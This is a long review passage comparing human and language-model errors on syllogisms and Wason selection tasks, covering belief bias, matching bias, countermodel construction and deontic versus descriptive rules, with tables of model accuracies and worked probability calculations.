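The study also compared people's and models' accuracy on individual items. Conflict items are hard for both, which alone would produce some correlation. The researchers therefore controlled for condition, and people and models still tended to do badly on the same syllogisms (t(345) = 4.98, p < 0.001). The strength of this relationship can be estimated with the usual conversion, r = t ÷ √(t² + df), where df is the 345 degrees of freedom. This gives a correlation of about 0.26, which would mean that human difficulty explains about 7% of the remaining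 variation in the models' accuracy. The estimate is rough because the study used a more complicated regression. The true link could be stronger, since only a few people answered each item and noisy averages weaken a correlation.

Models were also more confident on the syllogisms that people answered faster, with condition and correctness controlled for (t(353) = −2.03, p < 0.05). Confidence here is the gap in log-probability between a model's first and second choices. The t-statistic converts to a correlation of only −0.11. Some sentences may also be harder to read than others, which could slow people down and make models less certain even if the two reason differently.

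*Position: On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) makes the more basic objection that calling a base model's invalid conclusion a fallacy assumes the model was aiming for validity, when it was only continuing the text plausibly. Given "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. Therefore", a base model will continue with "Ann had lunch", which doesn't follow, using the same internal circuits that produce valid conclusions in other cases. The objection is a good reason not to infer human-like reasoning from a base model's mistakes. However, the two instruction-trained models showed similar content effects, and a wrong answer is equally wrong for the person relying on it, whatever caused it.

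### Errors that don't depend on belief

People also make mistakes on syllogisms whose content they have no beliefs about. Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, studied such syllogisms using terms with no obvious connection, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers. They put 30 sets of these terms into each of the 64 possible forms of premise pair, which made 1,920 problems. For each problem, a model chose one of eight conclusions or "nothing follows". The human answers came from an earlier experiment in which 139 people each solved all 64 forms. The main models were four sizes of PaLM 2, which the researchers told to think step by step.

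On the 27 pairs of premises that have a valid conclusion, people were right about 50% of the time and the best model about 75%. Their accuracy was therefore quite different, but some of their errors were the same. One of the hardest problems has these premises:

- No artists are bakers.
- All bakers are chemists.

Most people conclude that no artists are chemists. This doesn't follow, because the premises allow an artist to be a chemist without being a baker. The valid conclusion is that some chemists are not artists, since any baker is a chemist by the second premise and not an artist by the first. People gave this answer only 3% of the time, and PaLM 2 did very badly on this form at every size.

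The order of the terms probably adds to the difficulty. The premises go from artists to bakers to chemists, and people prefer conclusions that go in the same direction. The only correct conclusion here goes from chemists to artists. All four PaLM 2 models were also biased toward the order of the premises, somewhat more strongly than people.

The correct answer assumes that there are some bakers, but "no artists are chemists" doesn't follow even if there are none.

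Of the 27 forms, those that were difficult for PaLM 2 were a subset of those that are difficult for people. People do little better than chance with "some bakers are artists; no bakers are chemists", from which it follows that some artists are not chemists. The two larger PaLM 2 models did much better on this form. They avoided some human errors and made others, but made few that people don't make. Meta's Llama 2 didn't fit this pattern. Its overall accuracy was close to people's, so a test that reported only accuracy would make it look more humanlike than PaLM 2. But it did poorly on some forms that people find easy, such as "some artists are bakers; all bakers are chemists".

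Because there were several possible wrong answers, Eisape and colleagues could also check whether models and people chose the same ones. Their answers were fairly highly correlated. People usually disagree with one another on the forms they get wrong, but on a few forms most of them confidently choose the same wrong conclusion. The three clearest cases among people also stood out in PaLM 2's answers, and the similarity was greater in the larger models.

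The biggest difference was on the other 37 pairs of premises, from which nothing follows. People are reluctant to answer "nothing follows", but PaLM 2 almost never gave that answer, so its accuracy on these pairs was close to 0%. The prompt was partly responsible, since the researchers found that asking in another way could produce the answer.

This result complicates another finding by Eisape and colleagues, who compared PaLM 2 with mReasoner, a computer simulation of the mental-models theory. The larger PaLM 2 models resembled versions of the simulation that search harder for counterexamples, even when the comparison included only wrong answers. But the comparison covered only the 27 forms with a valid conclusion. A real search for counterexamples should have led the models to answer "nothing follows" on the other 37, which have no valid conclusion.

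### Matching quantifiers

*A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners* (Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi, 2024) tested 12 open models in the same nine-answer format, using meaningful terms such as Siamese cats, cats and felines, and compared the results with a meta-analysis of six human studies. The table shows five of the models, and its last column gives the rank correlation between each model's accuracy and people's across the 27 forms with a valid conclusion.

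| | Valid conclusion, believable (%) | Valid conclusion, unbelievable (%) | Nothing follows (%) | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (all content) | 45 | | 41 | |
| Pythia 1.4B | 31 | 33 | 2 | 0.71 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 54 | 40 | 0.3 | 0.74 |
| LLaMA-3 8B, instruction-tuned | 78 | 65 | 30 | 0.30 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 59 | 54 | 10 | 0.80 |
| LLaMA-3 70B, instruction-tuned | 54 | 57 | 33 | 0.87 |

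The two instruction-tuned models resembled people in different ways. The larger one was less accurate on the same forms that people found difficult, but unbelievable conclusions did not lower its accuracy. The smaller one's accuracy fell 13 points on unbelievable conclusions, as a biased reasoner's would, but its pattern of accuracy across forms matched people's only weakly. The study had no invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, so it measured only half of the usual content effect.

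The untuned LLaMA-3 8B's accuracy dropped more, from 71% to 53%. The paper reports this drop as 10.44% in one table and 25.66% in another. Only the second figure fits the accuracies, when the drop is measured as a proportion of the original 71%.

The researchers also tried to predict the models' answers with the atmosphere heuristic, a simple rule from psychology that means choosing a conclusion that resembles the premises. If a premise contains "no", for example, the rule favours a negative conclusion, so it leads to the common wrong answer about artists and chemists. For the untuned LLaMA-3 8B, the rule predicted 83% of the mistakes on forms where nothing follows, 63% of those on other forms, and 92% of the correct conclusions. If the model used this rule, it would always reach a conclusion, which would explain why it rarely answered "nothing follows". According to the meta-analysis, the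 rule explains human reasoning poorly overall. A model can therefore share many of people's difficulties while relying more than they do on the wording of the premises.

Whether PaLM 2 beat people depends on which forms one counts. If the best PaLM 2 model was right on 75% of the 27 forms with a conclusion and almost none of the other 37, its accuracy over all 64 was about 32%. People's rates in the table, 45% on the 27 forms and 41% on the other 37, give about 43% overall. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from different experiments.

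### English and Japanese

Ando, Morishita and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models with NeuBAROCO*, adapted a Japanese test of human reasoning for use with language models, in both languages. They looked for belief bias, atmosphere effects and conversion errors, in which someone reads "all A are B" as "all B are A". The same group expanded the work a year later. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Reasoning Biases in Large Language Models Through Syllogism*, had results from 440 people for 80 multiple-choice problems. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

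| | Content agrees with belief | Content conflicts with belief |
|---|---|---|
| People, in Japanese | 51.2 | 59.7 |
| GPT-3.5, in Japanese | 40.0 | 35.0 |
| GPT-4, in Japanese | 97.5 | 100.0 |
| GPT-3.5, in English | 72.5 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, in English | 90.0 | 80.0 |

In English, both models did worse when the content conflicted with belief, which looks like the familiar human bias. But the people who took this test, in Japanese, did better on those problems, and neither model showed a clear effect in Japanese. The human result is weak evidence against belief bias, since only 20 problems had conflicting content and they may have had easier forms. Any problem with an odd premise, such as "all animals are tomatoes", also counted as conflicting, even if its conclusion was believable. Still, the test shows that it is risky to call a model's bias human-like based on a different human experiment.

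A second task had 790 problems, in which the model decided whether a conclusion followed from the premises, contradicted them or did neither. GPT-4, working in English without examples, scored 76% when the content agreed with belief and 62% when it conflicted. It scored 72% overall, but only 41% on problems that invite conversion errors and 51% on those that invite atmosphere effects. The correct answer to every problem in these two groups is "neither", and GPT-4 scored only 50% on "neither" problems in general. The conversion problems were therefore somewhat harder than the average "neither" problem, and the atmosphere problems were no harder. The paper treats the low scores in both groups as signs of human biases, but much of the effect could be the same reluctance to answer that nothing follows that PaLM 2 showed.

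The study also provides some evidence that most of GPT-4's errors, unlike many human errors, came after it had read the premises correctly. In one experiment, GPT-4 translated each English problem into logical notation before answering. It translated 87 of 90 problems correctly but answered only 75 correctly, so bad translations can explain at most three of its 15 errors.

### Models from 2025

Newer models make far fewer mistakes on standard syllogisms. Of the 14 models in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, the best four were at least 99% accurate and had an uncorrected belief bias below two points. Small models can still be strongly biased, as Kartáč and colleagues found with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.

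In *A Syllogistic Probe*, Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on the 24 syllogism forms that are valid in Aristotle's logic, nine of which are invalid in modern logic. Half of the 9,600 problems were about things that exist and half about things that don't, such as unicorns. A consistent reasoner should judge each form the same way in both halves. GPT-5 always did, in both English and Chinese, accepting the 15 forms that are valid in modern logic and rejecting the other nine.

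In English, Gemini 3 Pro accepted 63% of the arguments about real things and 98% of those about things that don't exist. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 70% to 84%. These shifts are odd because the nine disputed forms are valid only if the classes have members, yet the models accepted them more often when the classes were empty. The prompt may have enlarged the effect by asking the models to consider whether the classes were empty. This content effect is different from belief bias. The test included no argument that is invalid in both traditional and modern logic, so it cannot show whether these models would accept an ordinary fallacy with a believable conclusion.

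### Judging an argument and finding a counterexample

A correct verdict doesn't show that a model can explain what is wrong with an argument. *LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) tests this ability separately. In 600 of its problems, a model must identify which of six conclusions follow from a set of premises. In another 600, it must translate a sentence into logical notation. In the last 300, it must build a countermodel, a small imaginary world in which the premises of an invalid argument are true and its conclusion is false.

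The argument "All flowers need water, and all roses need water, so all roses are flowers" has a countermodel with just two things. One is a flower that needs water, and the other is a rose that needs water but isn't a flower. Both premises are true in this countermodel and the conclusion is false, so the argument is invalid. A computer program can check a countermodel like this without any information about roses.

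Most models were good at judging arguments and very bad at building countermodels. GPT-4o scored 87% on the first task and 10% on the second, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 96% and 13%. Of the wrong countermodels, 27% were incomplete or malformed. The other 73% were properly written but didn't refute the argument, usually because one of the premises was false in them. Choosing from a list is easier than constructing an answer, but the scores still suggest that these models did not reach their verdicts by looking for counterexamples.

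Qwen3-32B was the exception, scoring 97% on judging arguments and 89% on countermodels. It is a reasoning model, and its chains of thought were on average 7.5 times as long as the other models'. Rabern and colleagues accessed models through companies' interfaces in July and August 2025, so their results may not apply to later models, which often reason at length.

LogicSkills also compared English with invented words. Average accuracy in judging arguments was 81% in English and 83% with invented words, so familiar words made little difference. This doesn't rule out belief bias, because the English problems use sentences that nobody has a firm belief about, such as "A human chased a donkey that chased it".

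*An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026) found a smaller gap of the same kind in GPT-5. The model had to decide whether the statements in each of 256 syllogisms could all be true together and, if so, draw a diagram showing how. When the problems used words, GPT-5 made 255 correct decisions but gave a wrong explanation for 16 of them. The smaller GPT-5 nano made 250 correct decisions and gave a wrong explanation for 90 of them.

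### The errors that remain

As models make fewer mistakes, the remaining ones could become either more or less like people's. There is some evidence for both.

Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, tested 38 models on 383 problems designed to produce human fallacies. They relied on a theory that people treat an "either–or" statement as a question and accept whichever answer the next piece of information seems to support. Suppose that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. You then learn that Sally has a king. About 60% of people conclude that Mary has the ace. This doesn't follow, because Sally could also have a king if John has the queen and another player has the jack.

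The more capable models, as ranked by users' preferences, were no more accurate on these problems, but a larger share of their mistakes were ones the theory predicts people will make (ρ = 0.36, p = 0.03). Reversing the order of the premises also made many models commit fewer of these fallacies, as it does with people. The correlation is modest, and it may not mean that capable models reason more like people. Weak models make many careless or incoherent mistakes. If these disappear first, the predicted mistakes will make up a larger share of those that remain, even if they become no more common.

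The evidence in the other direction comes from *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026), which tested inferences on which textbook logic and ordinary judgment disagree. In classical logic, for example, "2 + 2 does not equal 5" implies "if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside", because an "if" statement with a false first part counts as true. Almost anyone would reject this inference, but the four reasoning models nearly always accepted it. Some models without reasoning training, told to think step by step, came closer to everyday judgment. Even the reasoning models often agreed with ordinary judgment that "you may have cake or fruit" implies "you may have cake", which standard formal logic doesn't support.

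The researchers took their standard of everyday judgment from work in logic and linguistics and tested no human participants, so the size of the difference from people is uncertain. But knowing about content effects doesn't prepare a reviewer for this kind of error, in which the model follows a formal rule to a conclusion that most people would find absurd.

On standard syllogisms, the best models are now clearly less like people in their accuracy, which is far above the human average, and in their belief bias, which is small or undetectable. They also reliably reject invalid arguments when asked to choose between "valid" and "invalid", but none of these later studies repeats the nine-answer test on which PaLM 2 almost never answered "nothing follows".

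We don't know whether the best models still fail on the same items as people. None of the studies of newer models collected human answers to the same problems or repeated Lampinen's comparisons of item difficulty and response time. The newest models they tested date from 2025. Repeating the comparisons with standard syllogisms would reveal little, because a model that is 99% accurate makes only one or two mistakes on 160 problems. Researchers would need arguments that both people and models often get wrong.

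## Selection tasks: familiar rules, arbitrary rules and the cards chosen

The best models show little or no belief bias on standard syllogisms, but they still do much better on some selection tasks than on others with the same logical form. In a selection task, the reasoner chooses the cards that could break a rule of the form "if p then q", and the standard answer is p and not-q. Because an answer is a set of cards rather than a single verdict, a wrong answer also gives some idea of where the reasoning failed.

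### People and models on the same rules

Lampinen and colleagues wrote 12 realistic rules (for example, clients who go skydiving must have a parachute), 12 arbitrary rules (for example, cards with a plural word must have a positive emotion) and 12 rules that used nonsense words. People and models had to choose exactly two of the four cards. There are six possible pairs, so a random guess is right 17% of the time.

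Overall, people did no better than chance. The researchers then recruited another 360 people and offered them a 50p bonus for a correct answer, but scores stayed low. Only the slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, beat chance, and only on realistic rules. The paper's regressions estimate that these slow participants were right roughly 38% of the time on a typical realistic rule and 16% on a typical arbitrary one, compared with about 12% and 8% for everyone else. The faster participants scored below chance because they strongly favoured one of the wrong pairs instead of guessing.

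The models were often more accurate than people. All five did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones, although for two of them the difference just missed statistical significance. Two of the larger models also beat chance on arbitrary rules.

People and models made different mistakes. For the rule about plural words, the cards show "crises", "dog", "happiness" and "anxiety", and the right answer is "crises" and "anxiety". People tended to choose "crises" and "happiness", the two cards that match the wording of the rule. Models did this less, and more often chose one of the emotions with "dog", which makes the "if" part false. As a rough estimate, the paper's regression on card pairs implies that, on arbitrary rules, the faster participants chose the matching pair about 62% of the time, compared with 21–35% for the five models. It implies that these participants chose "dog" with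 an emotion about 10% of the time, compared with 32–49% for the models.

Some of this difference may come from the scoring. The researchers used the same probability correction as on the syllogisms. Without it, some models' errors looked more like people's, and the larger PaLM 2 scored above 75% on all three kinds of rule. The advantage for realistic rules appeared with and without the correction. On the syllogisms, people and models tended to fail on the same items, but the researchers detected no such tendency here.

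Two further sets of rules help to show what makes a rule "realistic". One set combined sensible parts into nonsensical rules, such as "if they are doctors, then they must have a parachute". Models scored well above chance on these, and the PaLM 2 models did even better than on the sensible rules. The other set contradicted common sense, for example by requiring skydivers to have a wetsuit, and models generally scored close to chance on it. Models could therefore reason well about unfamiliar rules, but did badly when a rule went against what they had learned.

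People can also do badly with a familiar rule. Grander, Mosub and Kordova (2026), in *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, asked people to check a rule that passengers flying abroad must present a passport. Only 19% of the 58 people who took the test in English chose the two correct checks, whereas about 70% of people solve the classic drinking-age problem. In August 2025, GPT-4o got the passport problem right in 84% of 58 attempts, Claude 4 Sonnet in 93% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in all of them. (The paper prints 98% for Claude, but its counts are 54 right and 4 wrong.) In Russian, GPT-4o's accuracy was only 45%, slightly below the 49% of the people who took the test in that language. The study had no arbitrary rule, so it can't measure a content effect, but it shows how much human scores vary between versions of the task.

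Earlier small models were much weaker, though results from that period are weak evidence about current models. *Evaluating the Deductive Competence of Large Language Models* (Seals and Shalin, 2023) tested four models with about 7 billion parameters each on 350 problems. The models solved about 30% of problems with social rules, where chance was again 17%. Like people, they did better on social rules than on other realistic rules, but they did not do clearly better on familiar rules than on unfamiliar ones. They also often chose neither of the two "if" cards, which people almost never do. Some answers from this period were incoherent. In *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), Google's Bard named one card to turn over in a supposedly easier version of the task, then concluded that there was no need to turn it over.

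### Telling matching bias from confirmation bias

Peter Wason thought that people choose p and q because they look for evidence that confirms the rule. Later researchers proposed matching bias, in which people choose the cards the rule names and pay too little attention to words like "not". The two explanations predict different choices only when the rule contains a negation.

*Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to language models. The table gives the four forms of one rule from the paper, for cards showing 7, 8, b and B.

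| Rule | Correct cards | Confirmation bias predicts | Matching bias predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the number is prime, then the letter is lowercase. | 7, B | 7, b | 7, b |
| If the number is prime, then the letter is not lowercase. | 7, b | 7, B | 7, b |
| If the number is not prime, then the letter is lowercase. | 8, B | 8, b | 7, b |
| If the number is not prime, then the letter is not lowercase. | 8, b | 8, B | 7, b |

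Someone who looks for confirmation chooses different cards as the rule changes, and is always wrong. Someone who only matches words chooses 7 and b every time, which happens to be correct for the second rule. A person could therefore get a perfect score on a test that used only rules of the second form just by matching words.

The study had 80 deontic and 80 descriptive problems, with 20 of each type in each of the four forms. The deontic rules used words like "must" or "must not", as in "if the lamp is on, then the visitor must enter the room". The researchers left out rules that only give permission, because no card can break them. If visitors are allowed to enter when the lamp is on, they may also stay outside. The descriptive rules paired their two parts arbitrarily, as in Wason's original puzzle. Models could choose any number of cards, and an answer was correct only if it contained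 both right cards and no others.

The researchers tested nine open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download. Four were reasoning models. The other five answered directly in one condition and wrote a chain of thought in another. These are their accuracies, in percent, without worked examples in the prompt:

| Model | Deontic | Descriptive | Gap | Deontic, chain of thought | Descriptive, chain of thought |
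|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (reasoning) | 100.0 | 70.0 | 30.0 | – | – |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 98.8 | 60.0 | 38.8 | – | – |
| Qwen3-14B (reasoning) | 97.5 | 52.5 | 45.0 | – | – |
| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning) | 67.5 | 40.0 | 27.5 | – | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.5 | 38.8 | 38.7 | 62.5 | 37.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5 | 52.5 | 10.0 | 83.8 | 45.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 58.8 | 28.7 | 30.1 | 43.8 | 10.0 |
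| OLMo 2 32B | 36.2 | 21.2 | 15.0 | 57.5 | 41.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.5 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 38.8 | 18.8 |

Every model did better on deontic rules than on descriptive ones, whichever prompt it received. The paper's text gives the largest gap as 41.2 points, but its table shows a gap of 45 points for Qwen3-14B. Three of the four reasoning models were almost perfect on deontic rules but got between 30% and 48% of the descriptive problems wrong.

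Asking for a chain of thought had mixed effects. It helped OLMo 2 and the smallest Gemma on both kinds of rule, but lowered Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on both, by 15 and 19 points. When that model wrote out its reasoning about deontic rules with no negation, it usually chose both "if" cards, and it chose the not-q card, which could reveal a violation, only 10% of the time. Gemma 3 27B's accuracy fell by 15 points on deontic rules, and it solved one fewer descriptive problem. Llama 3.3 improved by 21 points on deontic rules and got 7.5 points worse on descriptive ones, so its content effect almost quadrupled.

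Lampinen and colleagues had found that chains of thought could improve strong models' accuracy on arbitrary and nonsense rules, especially when the prompt included examples of exactly the reasoning required. Abe and colleagues simply told models to reason step by step. Neither result justifies relying on a chain of thought to remove the content effect in a model without testing it on that model.

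The errors on deontic rules look more like matching bias than confirmation bias. gpt-oss-20b wrongly chose the card that made the "then" part true 52.5% of the time when that part had no negation, but only 7.5% of the time when it was negated. Confirmation bias would have led it to choose that card in both cases. Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 showed the same pattern even more strongly. Matching bias doesn't fit every model, since Gemma 3 12B often added the "if" card that the rule didn't name. Among the reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b made no errors on these rules.

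The study collected no new human data. It compares the models' results with published findings that fewer than 10% of people solve the descriptive task, that people do better on deontic rules, and that people who err tend to choose the cards mentioned in the rule. The effect therefore runs in a similar direction in people and models, but there is no evidence about whether they struggle with the same rules.

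### The extra cards that reasoning models choose

On descriptive rules, the reasoning models departed from matching bias. They nearly always chose the right "if" card, and in most cases also chose the card that could refute the rule. Their usual mistake was to choose an extra card, often one the rule didn't name.

An ambiguity in the problems may explain many of these additions. In the sample prompt from Abe and colleagues, the rule is that if a symbol is a spiral, the opposite side is a primary colour. The cards show a spiral, a triangle, red and green, and the expected answer is the spiral and green. But the prompt does not specify that each card has a symbol on one side and a colour on the other. A solver who takes the wording literally should therefore turn the triangle too, because it might have a spiral on its back. The side opposite that spiral would be a triangle rather than a primary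 colour, which would make the rule false.

Negation creates a similar problem. In another item, a card without a musical note on one side must not have a word for a feeling on the other. The cards show a musical note, a percent sign, "Sad" and "Fast", and the expected answer is the percent sign and "Sad". However, "Fast" isn't a musical note either, so that card would break the rule if it had a word for a feeling on the back. Both gpt-oss models chose the percent sign, "Sad" and "Fast", which is correct if the rule is read literally. The study counts this answer as an error and describes it as difficult to interpret as confirmation bias.

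The models' choices broadly fit this explanation. Together, the four reasoning models chose the unnecessary "then" card in about 43% of answers when the "if" part of a descriptive rule was negated, and in about 6% when it wasn't. Of gpt-oss-120b's 24 wrong answers, 17 involved one of the two additions just described. It chose the extra "if" card in 8 of the 20 problems without negation, and the extra "then" card in 9 of the 20 with two negations.

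The gap of 30 points probably overstates how much worse gpt-oss-120b reasons about descriptive rules, but its real accuracy wasn't necessarily 91%. Not every rule's wording calls for an extra card, and a marker who read the rules strictly literally would fail some answers that the study counts as correct. We also don't have the models' reasoning on these items, which might show why they added the cards. The deontic problems leave less room for this ambiguity, since nobody would expect a card that gives the weather on one side to give it on the other side too. Stating what is on each side of the cards would remove the ambiguity.

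### Why familiar rules help people

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for the human version of the effect. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak argued in 1985 that people have general knowledge about permissions and obligations, which they called pragmatic reasoning schemas. As Holyoak and Cheng (1995) describe them, these schemas contain knowledge of the regulations that people in authority make to control others' behaviour. For the drinking-age rule, the permission schema supplies four pieces of advice:

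- A person who drinks beer must be old enough.
- A person who drinks something else can be any age.
- A person who is old enough may drink beer or not.
- A person who is too young must not drink beer.

Under the first and last, you check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, so you reach the standard answer without any general understanding of "if". The main evidence for this theory is that people also do better with an abstract permission rule about an unnamed action and its precondition, where familiarity can't help. Critics replied that such problems differed from the standard task in other ways too. *Evoking the Permission Schema* (Kroger, Cheng and Holyoak, 1993) therefore studied the effects of putting explicit negatives on the cards and asking people to check for violations.

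In 1989, Leda Cosmides proposed a more specific theory, that natural selection gave people a specialised ability to detect cheaters, meaning those who take a benefit without paying its cost. For a switched rule, such as "if you pay the cost, then you take the benefit", the theory predicts that people will still check the person who took the benefit and the person who didn't pay. Those are now the q and not-p cards, so looking for cheaters leads to a logically wrong answer, although it helps with the normal rule. Seals and Shalin found that small models also did worse on switched social rules, but low accuracy alone doesn't show that they chose those two cards.

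Relevance theory, by contrast, attributes the effect to how people understand the rule. Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995) argue in *Relevance Theory explains the Selection Task* that people draw testable consequences from the rule, starting with the ones that come to mind most easily, and stop when the rule seems relevant enough. They then choose the cards that test those consequences. A rule about letters and numbers makes people think of cards with both an A and a 3, so they turn the A and the 3, whereas a drinking-age rule makes them think of underage drinkers, so they check the beer and the 16-year-old. On this view, a descriptive rule should also become easy if its context makes people think of the cases that would break it.

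Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argue that choosing the p and q cards can be a sensible way to gather evidence. Suppose that 10% of all cards have p and 20% have q, and that you think it equally likely that the rule is true and that p and q are unrelated. If the rule is true, every p card is also a q card, so half of the q cards have p on the other side. If p and q are unrelated, only 10% do. Turning a q card therefore gives you useful evidence. Turning a not-q card usually tells you little, because the chance of finding p is 0% if the rule is true and only 10% if p and q are unrelated.

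The expected gain in information from a card is

H(½(x + y)) − ½[H(x) + H(y)],

where x and y are the chances of a given result under the two hypotheses, and H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) measures uncertainty in bits. In this example, the gain is 0.61 bits for p, 0.15 for q, 0.05 for not-q and 0.01 for not-p. People's preferences usually come in the same order. Oaksford and Chater (1995), in *Information gain explains relevance which explains the selection task*, make the further claim that expected information explains what Sperber's group means by relevance.

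The calculation treats the four cards as a sample from a larger pack. If the rule is only about the four cards on the table, the q card can't refute it, so there is no reason to turn it. The result also depends on how common p and q are. If q is "not lowercase" and 80% of cards are not lowercase, the gain from the q card falls to about 0.001 bits, while the gain from the not-q card is still 0.05 bits. The best choice is now the lowercase letter, the card named in the rule. So negation can distinguish matching from confirmation, but not clearly from a search for informative cards.

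Language models have no evolved ability to detect cheaters, so their results show that a system can do better on deontic rules without one, though they can't settle which theory is right about people. Many of the deontic rules Abe and colleagues used don't involve an exchange of benefits. One example is that a guard must unlock the door if it is sunny, which isn't an especially familiar rule either. In models, at least, something about obligations or everyday situations seems to help even when the particular rule is new.

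Those two possibilities are hard to separate because the deontic rules in that study say "must" and describe people doing things, while the descriptive rules mostly concern symbols and words on cards. However, the word "must" is not enough to make a rule as easy as a realistic one, since the arbitrary rules of Lampinen and colleagues also used it and were still harder.

### Is the gap an error?

People who choose different cards for the two kinds of rule aren't necessarily being inconsistent or making a mistake, if the two kinds of rule set different tasks. With a deontic rule, the task is to find people who break it. The rule still applies when they do, so a 16-year-old ordering a beer doesn't make the age limit false. With a descriptive rule, the task is to find out whether the rule is true, and there is more than one reasonable way to gather evidence about that.

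Psychologists have tried to separate the effect of the kind of rule from the effect of what people are asked to do with it. Noveck and O'Brien (1996), in *To What Extent Do Pragmatic Reasoning Schemas Affect Performance on Wason's Selection Task?*, varied whether people reasoned from a rule they took as given or about a rule whose truth was in question. Girotto, Kemmelmeier and colleagues (2001), in *Inept reasoners or pragmatic virtuosos?*, had the same people test a rule both descriptively and deontically. In both versions, the same rule could lead people to choose either p and q or p and not-q, depending on the context. This supports relevance theory and means that the difference between the two tasks can't fully explain people's choices, because people can find either task easy or hard.

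The objection doesn't explain the results of the strongest model. If gpt-oss-120b had switched to searching for informative cards when it tested descriptive rules, it should often have chosen q and left out not-q. Instead, it chose p every time and not-q 95% of the time. When the "then" part had no negation, it chose q in only 5% of problems. It chose cards that could reveal counterexamples to both kinds of rule, and most of its apparent errors came from checking more cards than the researchers expected.

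The objection fits Gemma 3 27B better. On descriptive rules whose "then" part had no negation, this model chose q 70% of the time and not-q only 5%. On deontic rules of the same form, it chose q 12.5% of the time and not-q 75%. We would expect these choices from a model that looks for violations of deontic rules and for informative evidence about descriptive ones, although matching bias could also produce the choices on the descriptive rules. But Abe and colleagues describe a single basic prompt, in which the model is asked which of the four cards one should turn over to check whether the rule holds. The model's usual choice on the descriptive rules was wrong for that question, because a q card can't show that the rule is false for those four cards, while a not-q card can.

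A model with Gemma's pattern might do well at checking expense claims against a spending limit but overlook the cases that would refute a general claim about the same data. Good results on compliance checks are therefore not evidence that a model can test hypotheses. A better test would present the same rule both as a requirement to enforce and as a claim to test, state what kind of information is on each side of every card, and say whether the rule covers only those cards. None of these studies of models did all three.

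### Why the gap is larger than on syllogisms

One model, gpt-oss-20b, was tested on both syllogisms and selection tasks. Its measured belief bias on syllogisms was less than one point, but on selection tasks it was 27.5 points more accurate with deontic rules than with descriptive ones. The two figures aren't directly comparable. The syllogism test compares conclusions that people believe with ones they don't, while the selection task compares obligations with arbitrary pairings, such as spirals with primary colours, about which nobody has a prior belief. A model could therefore have no belief bias and still apply one kind of rule less accurately.

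The scoring also makes the selection gap look larger. A syllogism usually has two possible answers, so a guess is right half the time. A selection task with four cards and no fixed number of choices has 16 possible answers, and one wrong card makes the whole answer wrong. When each card is scored separately, gpt-oss-120b made the right decision about 92% of the time on descriptive rules and 100% on deontic ones, a gap of 8 points instead of 30. Some of those 8 points probably come from the ambiguity about the backs of the cards, which standard syllogisms don't have.

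Training data may also contribute. Ordinary text contains many rules about what people must do and discussions of who has broken them. Arbitrary rules about cards are much rarer outside descriptions of Wason's puzzle, where the usual wrong answer often appears beside the right one. No experiment on these models has tested this explanation.

Finally, the selection task may require a skill that judging syllogisms doesn't. Solving it requires working out what a counterexample would look like and which cards could hide one. Rabern and colleagues found that many models that judge arguments well are poor at constructing counterexamples. This could explain why Gemma 3 27B so rarely turned the not-q card on descriptive rules, but it can't explain the gap for gpt-oss-120b, which almost always turned it.

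## Why models confuse validity with plausibility, and what reduces it

Nobody programs a language model to favor arguments with believable conclusions, so it must acquire this bias in training. Lampinen and colleagues suggest two ways this could happen. First, people make belief-driven mistakes when they write about arguments, and a model that learns to predict their text may learn to make the same mistakes. Second, even without such mistakes, most of what people write is believable, so a model predicts text better if it gives believable conclusions a higher probability.

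Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture a more specific version of the second explanation. In most texts that contain logical arguments, the valid arguments have true premises, and therefore true conclusions. A model would seldom be trained on a valid argument for an absurd conclusion, so it could learn to treat believability as a sign of validity.

### Belief bias without any errors to copy

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the second explanation works. Suppose that a model's training text contains 600 valid arguments and 400 invalid ones. The conclusion is believable in 90% of the valid arguments and 45% of the invalid ones, which makes 540 valid and 180 invalid arguments with believable conclusions. By Bayes' rule,

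P(valid | believable) = 540 ÷ (540 + 180) = 75%.

For unbelievable conclusions, the chance is 60 ÷ (60 + 220), or 21%. A reasoner who went only by the conclusion would judge about 76% of these arguments correctly.

Suppose the reasoner also gets evidence from the argument's form. Before the reasoner looks at the form, the odds that an argument is valid are 3 to 1 if its conclusion is believable and about 0.27 to 1 if it isn't. Weak evidence might double the odds when the argument is valid and halve them when it is invalid. Strong evidence might multiply or divide them by 20. The table shows the resulting percent probability that the argument is valid.

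| | Weak evidence from form | Strong evidence from form |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 86 | 98 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 35 | 85 |
| Invalid, believable | 60 | 13 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 12 | 1 |

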